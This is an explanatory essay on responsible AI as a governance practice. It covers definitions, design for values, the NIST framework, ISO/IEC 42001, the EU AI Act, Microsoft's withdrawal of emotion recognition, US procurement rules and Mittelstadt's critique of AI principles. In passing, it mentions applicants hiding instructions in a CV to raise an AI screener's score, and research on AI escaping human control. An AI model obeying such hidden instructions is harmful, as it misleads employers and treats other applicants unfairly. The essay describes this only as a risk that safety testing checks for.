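# Responsible AI as a governance framework: how companies turn values into rules, checks and duties

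## What "responsible AI" means and where the term came from

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence under rules, roles and checks that express moral, ethical and legal values, such as fairness, privacy and honesty about how a decision was made. Companies make people responsible for turning each value into a requirement, checking the system against it, and acting when the system fails.

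Responsible AI is the attempt to settle in advance who does what, so that someone owes an answer to the people an AI system affects. For example, an employer with several hundred applicants for one job might buy software that scores every CV and passes the top thirty to a recruiter. An applicant with ten years of relevant experience is rejected within the hour. She wants to know whether the score was fair, why she got it, and how to get it corrected if it was wrong. The recruiter never saw her CV. The software firm can say that the employer chose the cut-off, and it may have built its tool on a language model from another company, whose engineers did not have hiring in mind. Each of them can point to somebody else, and nobody owes her an answer unless they agreed beforehand who does what.

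### How it differs from similar terms

People use the term "responsible AI" loosely. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only five that defined "responsible" AI. Many authors used it interchangeably with "ethical" or "trustworthy" AI. The count probably understates how many definitions existed, because the search terms did not include "responsible" but did require a word beginning with "privacy". The definition the reviewers went on to propose includes privacy, as one would expect from that search.

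Still, the term is used loosely, including inside companies. IBM's explainer *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024) first calls it "a set of principles" and later "a socio-technical practice" made up of people, processes, tools and governance. "Practice" is the more useful word, since a company can publish principles without changing how it works. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also leans towards practice, describing responsible AI practices as helping to align decisions about design, development and use with an organisation's aims and values.

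Those decisions belong to people, as Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who did much to establish the term, argues in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She argues that responsible AI asks more of the people and organisations involved, and does not excuse the makers of machines by handing responsibility to the machines. It also covers the decision to use AI in the first place, which she calls "question zero". The employer in the example could instead have hired a second recruiter, or rewritten a job advert that drew the wrong applicants.

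AI ethics, in the narrow sense, is the study of what is right. An ethicist could work out whether it is wrong for a tool to reject a person because of patterns in other people's careers, but that would not settle which employee must fix the tool. In her 2019 book, reviewed by Yorke-Smith (2020), Dignum argued that ethics can stop at observing what happens, while responsible AI "demands action". This distinction fits the study of ethics better than it fits the research community known as AI ethics. That community also presses for regulation and for a say for the people affected, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

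Trustworthy AI is a property of a system. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a European Commission expert group, calls for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. NIST's longer list includes reliability, safety, security, explainability and fairness. Suppose the software firm's tool passes tests for all of these on warehouse jobs, and the employer then uses it to screen nurses. A certificate of trustworthiness would not have revealed the mistake, because the software itself has not changed. The distinction between a trustworthy system and responsible practice is not exact, since "lawful" and "accountable" describe what people do at least as much as what software is. Göllner and colleagues treat trust as an outcome of responsible AI, which seems right because people follow responsible practices to get a trustworthy system.

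AI safety is the work of preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems. Its researchers study, for instance, whether a system still works in conditions unlike those it was trained in, whether it pursues the aim its makers intended, and whether very capable systems could escape human control. A safety engineer would check whether an applicant can raise her score by hiding an instruction in her CV. But the hiring tool could pass every such check and still prefer people who resemble past hires, because the employer asked it to. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served.

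In the broad sense, responsible AI covers both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it as an umbrella term for efforts to make AI safe, ethical and good for society. Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted about 3,500 papers by how much they engaged with the other field and classed 95.4% as "disengagement".

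The second figure, 95.4%, mostly reflects papers that never mention the other field. The two researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they had a language model score each paper, and such papers get the lowest score. Someone measuring errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss human extinction. The co-authorship figure is therefore better evidence of a real split. In a company, that split could easily become two teams that use different vocabularies while working on the same hiring tool.

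Responsible AI includes legal compliance but goes beyond it. For example, where the law gives rejected job applicants no right to reasons, an employer can comply without giving any. Companies may also be tempted to offer voluntary good conduct in place of binding rules, and critics were already accusing them of this in 2019.

### From research policy to principles to law

The word "responsible" in "responsible AI" came from European research policy. The first public statements at EU level about "responsible research and innovation" date from May 2011, when officials and academics met for a workshop in Brussels, according to *Responsible research and innovation*. The idea was to think through the ethical, social and legal questions a technology raises while scientists are still developing it. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a guide that applies the idea to AI projects, calls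 this a "forward-looking approach to responsibility". This use of the word is slightly unusual, because in everyday speech people ask who was responsible after something has gone wrong.

Responsible AI also inherited the vagueness of responsible research and innovation. Von Schomberg (2013) noted in *A vision of responsible innovation* that the earlier concept had no agreed definition when the EU was about to make it a theme running through Horizon 2020, its large research funding programme.

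One strand of that movement was design for values, a method in which designers identify the values at stake and translate them into technical requirements. Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, applied it to AI. The result was a set of three principles, accountability, responsibility and transparency, which she shortened to ART. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, defines them roughly as follows:

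- Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users and others whom the system deals with. The rejected applicant should be able to get reasons, and the reasons should come from the way the tool actually reached its score.
- Responsibility is the role of people themselves, together with the system's capacity to answer for a decision and to identify errors. In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) she asks for a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer and developer.
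- Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the way a system decides and learns, and to govern the data it uses. An outsider with the right access should be able to run the applicant's CV again and see what moved the score.

This early version treated responsibility partly as a property of the AI system itself. In 2017 Dignum wanted AI systems to represent moral values and reason about them, and she wrote that no system could be truly intelligent without understanding responsibility. By 2022 her view had changed considerably, and she held that the people around an AI system, rather than the system itself, need to be ethical and responsible. The later view is much easier to use in governance, because a company can give a named manager the duty to investigate complaints about the CV tool and hold her to it, but can't do either with the tool itself.

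Meanwhile, many organizations were publishing AI principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. They coded the text of each document and counted how many mentioned each of eleven values. Companies had issued 19 of the sets and government agencies 18. Google and SAP, the German software company, both released theirs in 2018. Most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI that year, according to Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*.

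| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
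| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

The top five appear in more than half of the documents, but they reflect less agreement than people suggest when they cite them, as they often do, as a global consensus. The right-hand column shows the range of ideas grouped under each heading. One company might promise to remove bias from its training data, and another might promise rejected applicants a way to appeal. Both would count under justice and fairness, though only one of those promises helps the woman in the example. Jobin and colleagues reported that the issuers differed over what the values mean, why they matter, whom they bind and how to put them into practice. Responsibility,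 named in 60 documents, was "rarely defined". The agreement was also less than global, since the United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

The principles mostly lacked methods for putting them into practice, a gap central to the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's critique. Companies and public bodies have since tried to supply such methods. Microsoft has six principles, including fairness and inclusiveness, and its *Principles and approach* refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Standard that helps define requirements for product development. In 2023, NIST gave organisations a voluntary method for managing AI risks. The EU went furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which imposes legal duties on particular roles.

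An organisation that takes its values from an official document may find that the document later changes. In July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and a revision is in progress.

### The life of a system and the people who decide

An AI system goes through stages, and at each of them somebody makes a choice that the later stages can only partly undo. For the CV tool they run like this:

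1. Problem choice. The employer decides that reading CVs is the problem and that software should solve it. Dignum warns that the availability of data tends to drive this choice, so that what nobody recorded does not count as a problem.
2. Data. The software firm gathers old CVs and records of who got the job. Any prejudice of past recruiters comes with them.
3. Training. Engineers adjust the model until its scores match those records closely. They have to decide what a "good" candidate is, and "someone we hired before" is the convenient answer.
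4. Testing. The firm tries the tool on CVs it has not yet processed and compares results for different groups of applicants.
5. Release. Someone with the power to refuse decides whether customers get the tool. The employer then makes its own decision about switching it on.
6. Monitoring. Jobs and applicants change, and a tool that worked in spring may do badly by autumn. Staff need to watch the results and collect complaints.
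7. Withdrawal. Somebody turns the tool off, and ought to consider what to do about the people it wrongly rejected.

Company accounts often leave out the first and last stages on this list. Stryker, for instance, starts with data collection and ends with monitoring and improvement, omitting the decisions about whether to build a system and when to stop using it. Summaries of the NIST framework do cover the end of a system's life. For example, arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a page by a software documentation project, includes decommissioning.

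Distinguishing between a model and a product helps in working out who makes these choices. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a CV into a score. A product is the model plus everything else the customer gets, such as the screens, the instructions, the default cut-off and the connection to the employer's files. Many products can share one model, and a fair model can be part of an unfair product if, for example, the designers hide the button that lets a recruiter overrule a score.

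The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, or substantially changes it. The deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to the people it serves. Here the employer is the deployer, and the language-model company and the software firm are both developers. EU law calls the developer a "provider", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as anyone who develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that commissions a screening tool and runs it under its own brand can therefore be both provider and deployer, even if it charges nothing for the tool.

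The developer and deployer also know different things. The software firm knows what data went into the tool, while the employer knows what the job involves and who applied. NIST notes that the two may therefore judge the same system's characteristics differently. It makes all "AI actors", meaning people and organisations with an active role in the life of a system, jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is suitable at all. The term does not cover the applicant, who only sent in her CV.

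## How moral, ethical and legal values become requirements

Responsible AI draws on three kinds of values, which sometimes conflict. Moral values are what people believe is right, whether or not they have thought about it much. Ethical values are standards that someone has reasoned out and can defend, such as a profession's code of conduct. Legal values are those a state has written into rules that it enforces.

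Many philosophers use "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably, so the line between the two is partly a convention. The difference it marks is real, though. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, separates what people consider important from what they have reason to value. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of race, he notes, and that does not make discrimination valuable. (Confusingly, he uses "moral" for the reasoned kind.)

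Suppose the employer with the CV tool sets it to reject anyone with a career gap of more than six months, and local law allows this. The managers, who have never taken a career break themselves, may sincerely think the rule is fair. A recruiter who thinks it through will notice that it excludes people who were ill or caring for a parent, for a reason that has little to do with the job. The rule is lawful and fits the managers' moral views, but it is hard to defend ethically.

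Breaking the law can do some good. Suppose a software firm wants to know whether its tool marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, but it has no record of anyone's ethnicity, and the law forbids it to collect or guess this without consent. If its engineers guess from surnames anyway, they may uncover discrimination that nobody else would have found. But they also put their own judgement above the legislature's, and another firm that does the same may have worse reasons.

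Sometimes the law gives companies little guidance. Microsoft (2022) describes Custom Neural Voice, a product that creates a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real speaker's. Fraud law covers a caller who uses a cloned voice to steal, but it does not settle who should be able to buy the software. Microsoft restricted access, defined acceptable uses, and added technical controls to help ensure that the speaker had taken part in creating the voice.

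### Hard and soft ethics

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes hard from soft ethics by how each relates to the law. Hard ethics is the reasoning people use when they make, change or challenge a law. Soft ethics is the reasoning they use when they accept the law and ask what they should do beyond it. He compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not which are good.

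In hard ethics, a person may have a duty to do something the law forbids. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the woman who broke the law by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. In soft ethics, everything a person ought to do is also legal. An employer that drops its career-gap rule is practising soft ethics. A firm that campaigns for the right to collect ethnicity data for bias tests is practising hard ethics, as are engineers who collect it illegally because they think the law is wrong.

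Soft ethics only makes sense where the law is already reasonably good. Floridi rules it out where governments disregard human rights, and names China, North Korea and Russia as examples.

Most of what companies call responsible AI is soft ethics. Its weakness is that it takes the law as given, while large companies help to shape the law. Floridi counts lobbying for good legislation as hard ethics, but a company can also lobby against a rule that would make its own voluntary conduct compulsory. Discussing a House of Lords report on AI, Floridi suggests that fostering an ethical approach may be preferable to passing new laws. He discloses that Google funded the research. The distinction between hard and soft ethics is still useful, but that conclusion calls for caution.

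### From a value to a test

A value such as fairness is too general to build from, whatever its source. The value hierarchy, a tool from design for values, has three main levels, from top to bottom: the value, norms that state what respecting it means in a particular setting, and design requirements specific enough to check. Delft Design for Values (2018) notes that chicken housing was one of van de Poel's early examples. In this example, the value of animal welfare might lead to the norm that hens need enough living space, and then to the requirement of a minimum floor area per hen.

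Designers first have to decide what they mean by the value. Van de Poel gives three conceptions of privacy, and each would produce a different CV tool:

- If privacy means secrecy, the tool should collect as little as possible and delete it soon.
- If it means control, applicants need a screen where they can choose what to share, and change their minds later.
- If it means that information should stay in the setting where people gave it, the software firm should not use a CV sent for one job to train a product for other employers.

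Designers can also work upwards by asking what each requirement is for. If the tool requires a photograph and nobody can name a value that the photograph serves, designers should probably drop the requirement.

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), which Dignum co-wrote, sketches how this would work for a system that decides on mortgages. It proposes checking only the system's inputs and outputs, so that an outsider can test it without knowing how it works inside. The table follows one branch of the paper's example and adds a test at the bottom.

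| Level | Mortgage example | Where judgement enters | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Choosing to start from fairness | Other values, such as privacy |
| Conception | Fairness between bank and customer | Choosing this over fairness between customers, or over time | Whether two similar customers get the same answer |
| Norm | The bank lends to people who can afford the loan | Treating ability to pay as what matters | Need, such as a family's unsafe housing |
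| Requirement | Approve if monthly payments are below 30% of expected income | The 30% figure, and how to estimate income | Savings, debts, number of children |
| Test | Run 1,000 applications; fail the system if it refuses any that meet the requirement | Which 1,000 applications to use | People who never applied |

For a customer with an expected income of $4,000 a month, 30% is $1,200. If her payments would be $1,100, the system must approve her, and a single such refusal fails the test. If they would be $1,300, the bank can decide either way. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow for this because a customer with a high income may have plenty left after spending more than 30% of it on a mortgage. But a system that approves everybody also passes, even if some customers cannot repay their loans. The bank would need another requirement for when to refuse.

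To estimate expected income, the bank must also choose how far ahead to look. Over one year, a temporary worker may do as well as a permanent one, but over ten years she will probably do worse because she can't show what she will earn after her contract ends. Asking the couple about their plans to go part-time after having a baby would improve the estimate but invade their privacy. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that customers give the bank only the information they already give the tax agency.

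Their norm for fairness between customers shows how a fairness rule can introduce bias. It requires the same decision for customers in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. This would let the bank treat a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old differently because of their ages, which many people would call unfair.

Requirements also have to be easy enough to check, which favours crude rules. Comparing every decision with all similar past decisions would capture more of what people mean by fairness than the 30% rule does, but it is slow, and somebody must first define "similar". Simple rules can also fail when conditions change. A cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times, but it falls to zero if the central bank cuts its rate to zero.

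Companies turn principles into requirements in similar stages. Microsoft breaks a principle such as accountability into goals, including impact assessments and human oversight, then breaks each goal into steps that teams must take. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Standard under unchanged principles, along with a tool called ASSERT that turns written policies for AI agents into repeatable tests. The company calls its principles "durable". They probably are, but a broad principle like "fairness" can easily stay the same when most of the difficult choices are made in the goals and steps below it. Companies also struggle at these lower levels. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practice and found that guidelines and toolkits were often still poorly tailored to particular applications.

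### Microsoft and the reading of emotions

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering general access to software that guessed people's feelings from their faces. The software was part of Azure Face, a cloud service that other companies could build into their products. It also estimated gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. Microsoft closed it to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

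Microsoft's decision about emotion inference followed from a requirement in its Standard that a system be fit for its purpose. The company said emotion inference did not meet this requirement because experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and because the link between expression and feeling did not hold reliably across uses, regions and groups of people. It also cited privacy.

This failure differs from failing the mortgage test. Anyone can calculate whether a payment is below 30% of income, but nobody can judge whether an emotion detector is right without first agreeing on what it should detect. A tester can see whether a man has a beard, though, so doubts about the science can't explain why Microsoft withdrew beard detection too. The company also said customers could misuse such attributes to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services, which better explains their removal.

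The research group Emotional AI pointed out in *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face and to open-ended access. For other systems that infer emotions, Microsoft promised careful analysis, a much weaker commitment. It also kept the capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to people with visual impairments. If software can't reliably tell that a job candidate is nervous, it presumably can't reliably tell a blind user that her friend is sad. The exception makes more sense if Microsoft was weighing who would use the feature and what harm a mistake would do.

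No law seems to have required the withdrawal. Fortune (2022) reported that American and European legislators were still debating face recognition, although some jurisdictions already limited it. Microsoft wrote that laws were "lagging behind" and justified the decision by its own Standard. In Floridi's terms this was soft ethics, though the company may also have been preparing for rules it expected. The EU's AI Act later made part of the choice compulsory by banning systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

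### When values conflict

A company can specify each of its values carefully and still find that the requirements conflict. To test whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the firm needs to know which applicants belong to that group, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. Openness can also conflict with security. If the firm publishes exactly how its tool scores a CV, a rejected applicant can check her result, but other applicants can fill their CVs with the words that score well.

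Van de Poel describes four ways to handle conflicts between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can specify one of the values differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

The common scale is the least convincing option for the CV tool because someone would have to decide how much privacy equals how much fairness. Respecifying works better. If the firm defines privacy as control over personal information rather than secrecy, it can ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity for testing only. The firm might go further by inventing an arrangement in which an outside body holds the answers and the firm sees only group totals. Both are imperfect because people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. For openness,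 the firm could give each applicant the reasons for her own score and show the full method only to an auditor.

These methods deal with values that conflict within a design. People may also disagree about which values matter, and then negotiation tends to favour whoever has the most power. Van de Poel borrows a more hopeful idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. A privacy campaigner and a company lawyer might both want CVs deleted after six months, the campaigner on principle and the lawyer to reduce the damage from a data breach.

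### Whose values count

People who build AI have somewhat different priorities from everyone else. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained, respectively.

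Each person picked the five most important values from a list of twelve. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often. They also tended to rate the values as less important when asked about specific uses, such as a bank's system for rejecting loan applications.

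The researchers then asked respondents to choose between conflicting values. Most people in all three groups put privacy ahead of fairness, which complicates collecting sensitive data to test for bias. When fairness conflicted with performance, the representative sample split almost evenly. Practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for politics, demographics and the type of system. About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample.

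The practitioner result is suggestive at best. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 respondents through an open call on Twitter, and people who answer a call about AI values may care about them more than their colleagues do. The survey also defined the values for respondents, describing a fair system as one that "treats all people equally", which is one conception of fairness among several. The researchers acknowledge that a majority can be wrong and warn against turning preferences into prescriptions.

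Human rights offer a basis for requirements that depends less on who answers a survey. According to Floridi, any ethical approach, at least in the EU, takes as its minimum the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This minimum rules out some options whatever a company or its customers prefer, but it helps less with the conflicts above. Privacy and equality are both human rights, so the software firm can't decide from the Declaration alone whether to ask applicants for their ethnicity.

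Governments can also change the values they ask for. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

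The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "pervasive and destructive" ideology, and cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope in its images. A developer who adjusts an image generator to show more women as doctors could cite inclusiveness, one of Microsoft's six principles, while a federal official could cite the order to object to the change. The official would also be making a value judgement, because being neutral about ideological ideas requires first deciding which ideas are ideological.

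In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into contract terms in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the order's phrase "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for documents, including an acceptable use policy and a model card or something similar, and for a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. Where practicable, they are to avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

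The memo sets no pass mark, so an official who has read the documents still has to judge whether the model is neutral. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation may lose the contract. Viewed as a value hierarchy, the memo has values at the top and serious consequences at the bottom, but no agreed test between them.

The policy has since spread through federal purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of that purchasing, set its own AI contract language to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon issued guidance on the two principles the same month, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to an earlier draft of the GSA clause, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to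 Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The order's defenders can argue that a government, like any customer, may decide what it buys, and the order urges restraint in regulating models sold privately. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Buying and regulating are also harder to separate than the order implies, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the government.

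### Should companies choose?

One argument for letting companies choose their values is that they can act faster than legislators. Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers more than two years before the EU's ban on its use at work and in education took effect. Companies also know their products better than legislators do, and different companies can make different choices. Aler Tubella and colleagues imagine a customer who dislikes her bank's questions and moves to one that asks for less information but lends more cautiously. The 2025 order adds another argument, which is that a government that sets values centrally can choose ones that many people reject.

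The mortgage customer can switch banks, but competition does little for the job applicant, who did not choose the employer's software and may not know it exists. A voluntary choice also binds only the company that makes it, and only for as long as that company wants. Microsoft's withdrawal, for example, left rivals free to sell emotion inference. The people making these choices may also have different priorities from the people affected by them.

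The case for letting companies choose is strongest at the lower levels of the hierarchy, where a team has to pick the 30% or decide which CVs to test. It is weakest where the choice determines whose interests count, because the people who would lose usually have no say in it. Law and human rights can set limits there, but they will leave gaps. Where they do, Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. The employer could then keep its career-gap rule if it gave its reasons in writing.

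## What separates governance from an ethics statement

An ethics statement is a published list of values or principles. It creates no procedure and puts nobody in charge. AI governance consists of the rules, roles, decisions, evidence and consequences by which an organisation steers its use of AI. People outside a company can easily confuse the two, because ethics statements and governance documents both use words like "fairness" and "accountability".

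Six conditions help to tell them apart. Suppose the software firm behind the CV tool has promised to treat applicants fairly. The promise counts as governance if the firm also has:

1. A rule specific enough to break. Nobody can prove that the firm has broken "we value fairness". If the rule is that two CVs differing only in a career gap must score within two points of each other, a tester can look for a pair that breaks it.
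2. A named owner. One person answers for the rule and can't pass complaints on to a committee. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, few companies with published principles define who must build them into daily work.
3. A decision point that can stop a release. Someone looks at the test results before customers get a new version, and has the power to refuse.
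4. Recorded evidence. The firm keeps its results, including the bad ones, so that others can later find out what it knew at the time.
5. A consequence for breach. The firm might have to withdraw the version, or the manager who approved it might lose a bonus.
6. A check by someone outside the team. The people who built the tool want to ship it, so somebody with no stake in the launch date should look at the evidence too.

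The conditions depend on each other. An owner who can't stop a release can only object to it, and the power to stop releases is hard to use without a specific rule to cite. The fifth condition should also include remedies for the people affected, because cutting a manager's bonus doesn't help the rejected applicant. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes remedies in its guidance for companies that develop or use AI. The law firm Reed Smith summarises that guidance in six steps.

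### Testing two well-known frameworks

A bare list of principles fails all six conditions. The NIST framework does much better. It divides the work into four functions, which for the CV tool would look roughly like this:

- Govern: the firm writes its policies, assigns roles and trains its staff. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: the firm describes the setting, such as which jobs the tool will screen for and whom a wrong score would hurt.
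- Measure: the firm tests for those harms and tracks the results.
- Manage: the firm ranks the risks, decides whether to go ahead, and plans what to do when something goes wrong.

A firm that did all of this well would meet most of the conditions. But NIST does not check who follows the framework, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The software firm could decide that a ten-point penalty for a career gap is tolerable and still follow every step.

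Companies can also be vague about how closely they follow the NIST framework. In its February 2025 blog post *Responsible AI*, Google described its annual progress report as "now based on" the framework. In the report itself, Google (2025) wrote more cautiously that its work "reflects key concepts" in guidelines like NIST's.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Among other things, it requires the organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, carry out internal audits and correct failures. The organisation can also seek certification from an outside body, which inspects its processes and can later withdraw the certificate.

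| Condition | Bare list of principles | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | No | The organisation writes its own | The organisation writes its own |
| Named owner | No | Asks for documented roles | Requires assigned roles |
| Power to stop a release | No | Asks for a decision on whether to proceed | The organisation sets its own release requirements |
| Recorded evidence | No | Asks for documentation | Requires it |
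| Consequence | No | None from NIST | Corrective action; possible loss of the certificate |
| Outside check | No | Recommends assessors who did not build the system | Internal audit, plus an outside body for certification |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation and its processes. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, compare it to certification under ISO 9001, which covers a company's quality management but doesn't specify what its products must do. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for each high-risk system. The EU has not recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard, the kind a company can follow to show that it complies with the Act. An employer who sees the certificate on the software firm's website can conclude that the firm has a process for assessing its tool, but not that the tool passed or that the firm set a sensible pass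 mark.

Jarvers is the AI governance officer of a certified start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, so the two researchers had unusually good access. They ran a workshop in which the developers went through 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The developers favoured requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw those meant for verification as box-ticking. This is awkward for governance, because recorded evidence and outside checks are both forms of verification. Ten people at one start-up can't represent an industry, but their reaction is plausible, because developers see the hours that go into a log and may never meet the person who needs it three years later.

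### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, many sets of AI principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance was not yet a reason for optimism, even though doctors have used their principles for decades. In his view, principles work in medicine because four other things support them, and AI development lacked all four.

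Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning they must put their patients' interests first. AI developers generally still owe such duties mainly to shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception because an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve some of its risk reports. But drug companies and private hospitals also need to make money, and Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients. If so, medicine's common aim depends heavily on law.

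Medicine also has a long professional history, in which doctors revised their standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Mittelstadt found the codes of the main computing associations short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers now have more shared reference points, including the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. But developers still come from many disciplines and have no equivalent of the training and licensing that give doctors a common idea of good practice.

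His premise about the lack of proven methods needs more updating. Many methods now exist, but few have been proven. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that researchers rarely test their tools with working development teams. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed the field and found a mismatch between the systemic barriers and the existing approaches, which are mostly narrow and technical. A toolkit for measuring bias won't help much if nobody has the authority to delay a launch.

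The biggest change is in legal accountability. Mittelstadt pointed out that a negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, while AI developers faced little legal accountability beyond data protection law. Since then, the EU has passed the AI Act, and California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Medicine still has stronger accountability, because a company required to publish a framework decides much of its content, and an individual engineer has no licence to lose. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with face recognition for the police, but he noted that similar proposals for computing professionals had made little progress.

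One of the four premises has weakened a great deal, and the other three have weakened somewhat less. His conclusion still holds, partly because it is modest. Nothing guarantees ethical conduct, and he accepts that medicine's standards have not entirely prevented negligence. A more interesting claim is that principles change very little without other support, and researchers have tested a version of it.

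### Does reading a code change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, affects ethical decisions in software development. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer.

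The researchers split the participants into two groups at random. They told 90 people (34 students and 56 professionals) only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 78 (29 students and 49 professionals) that the backbone was the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

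McNamara and colleagues tested 11 scenarios and found no statistically significant difference between the choices of people who saw a code of ethics and those who didn't, among either students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals, 5 of the 49 who saw the code chose to copy the data, as did 6 of the 56 who didn't see it, or about a tenth of each group.

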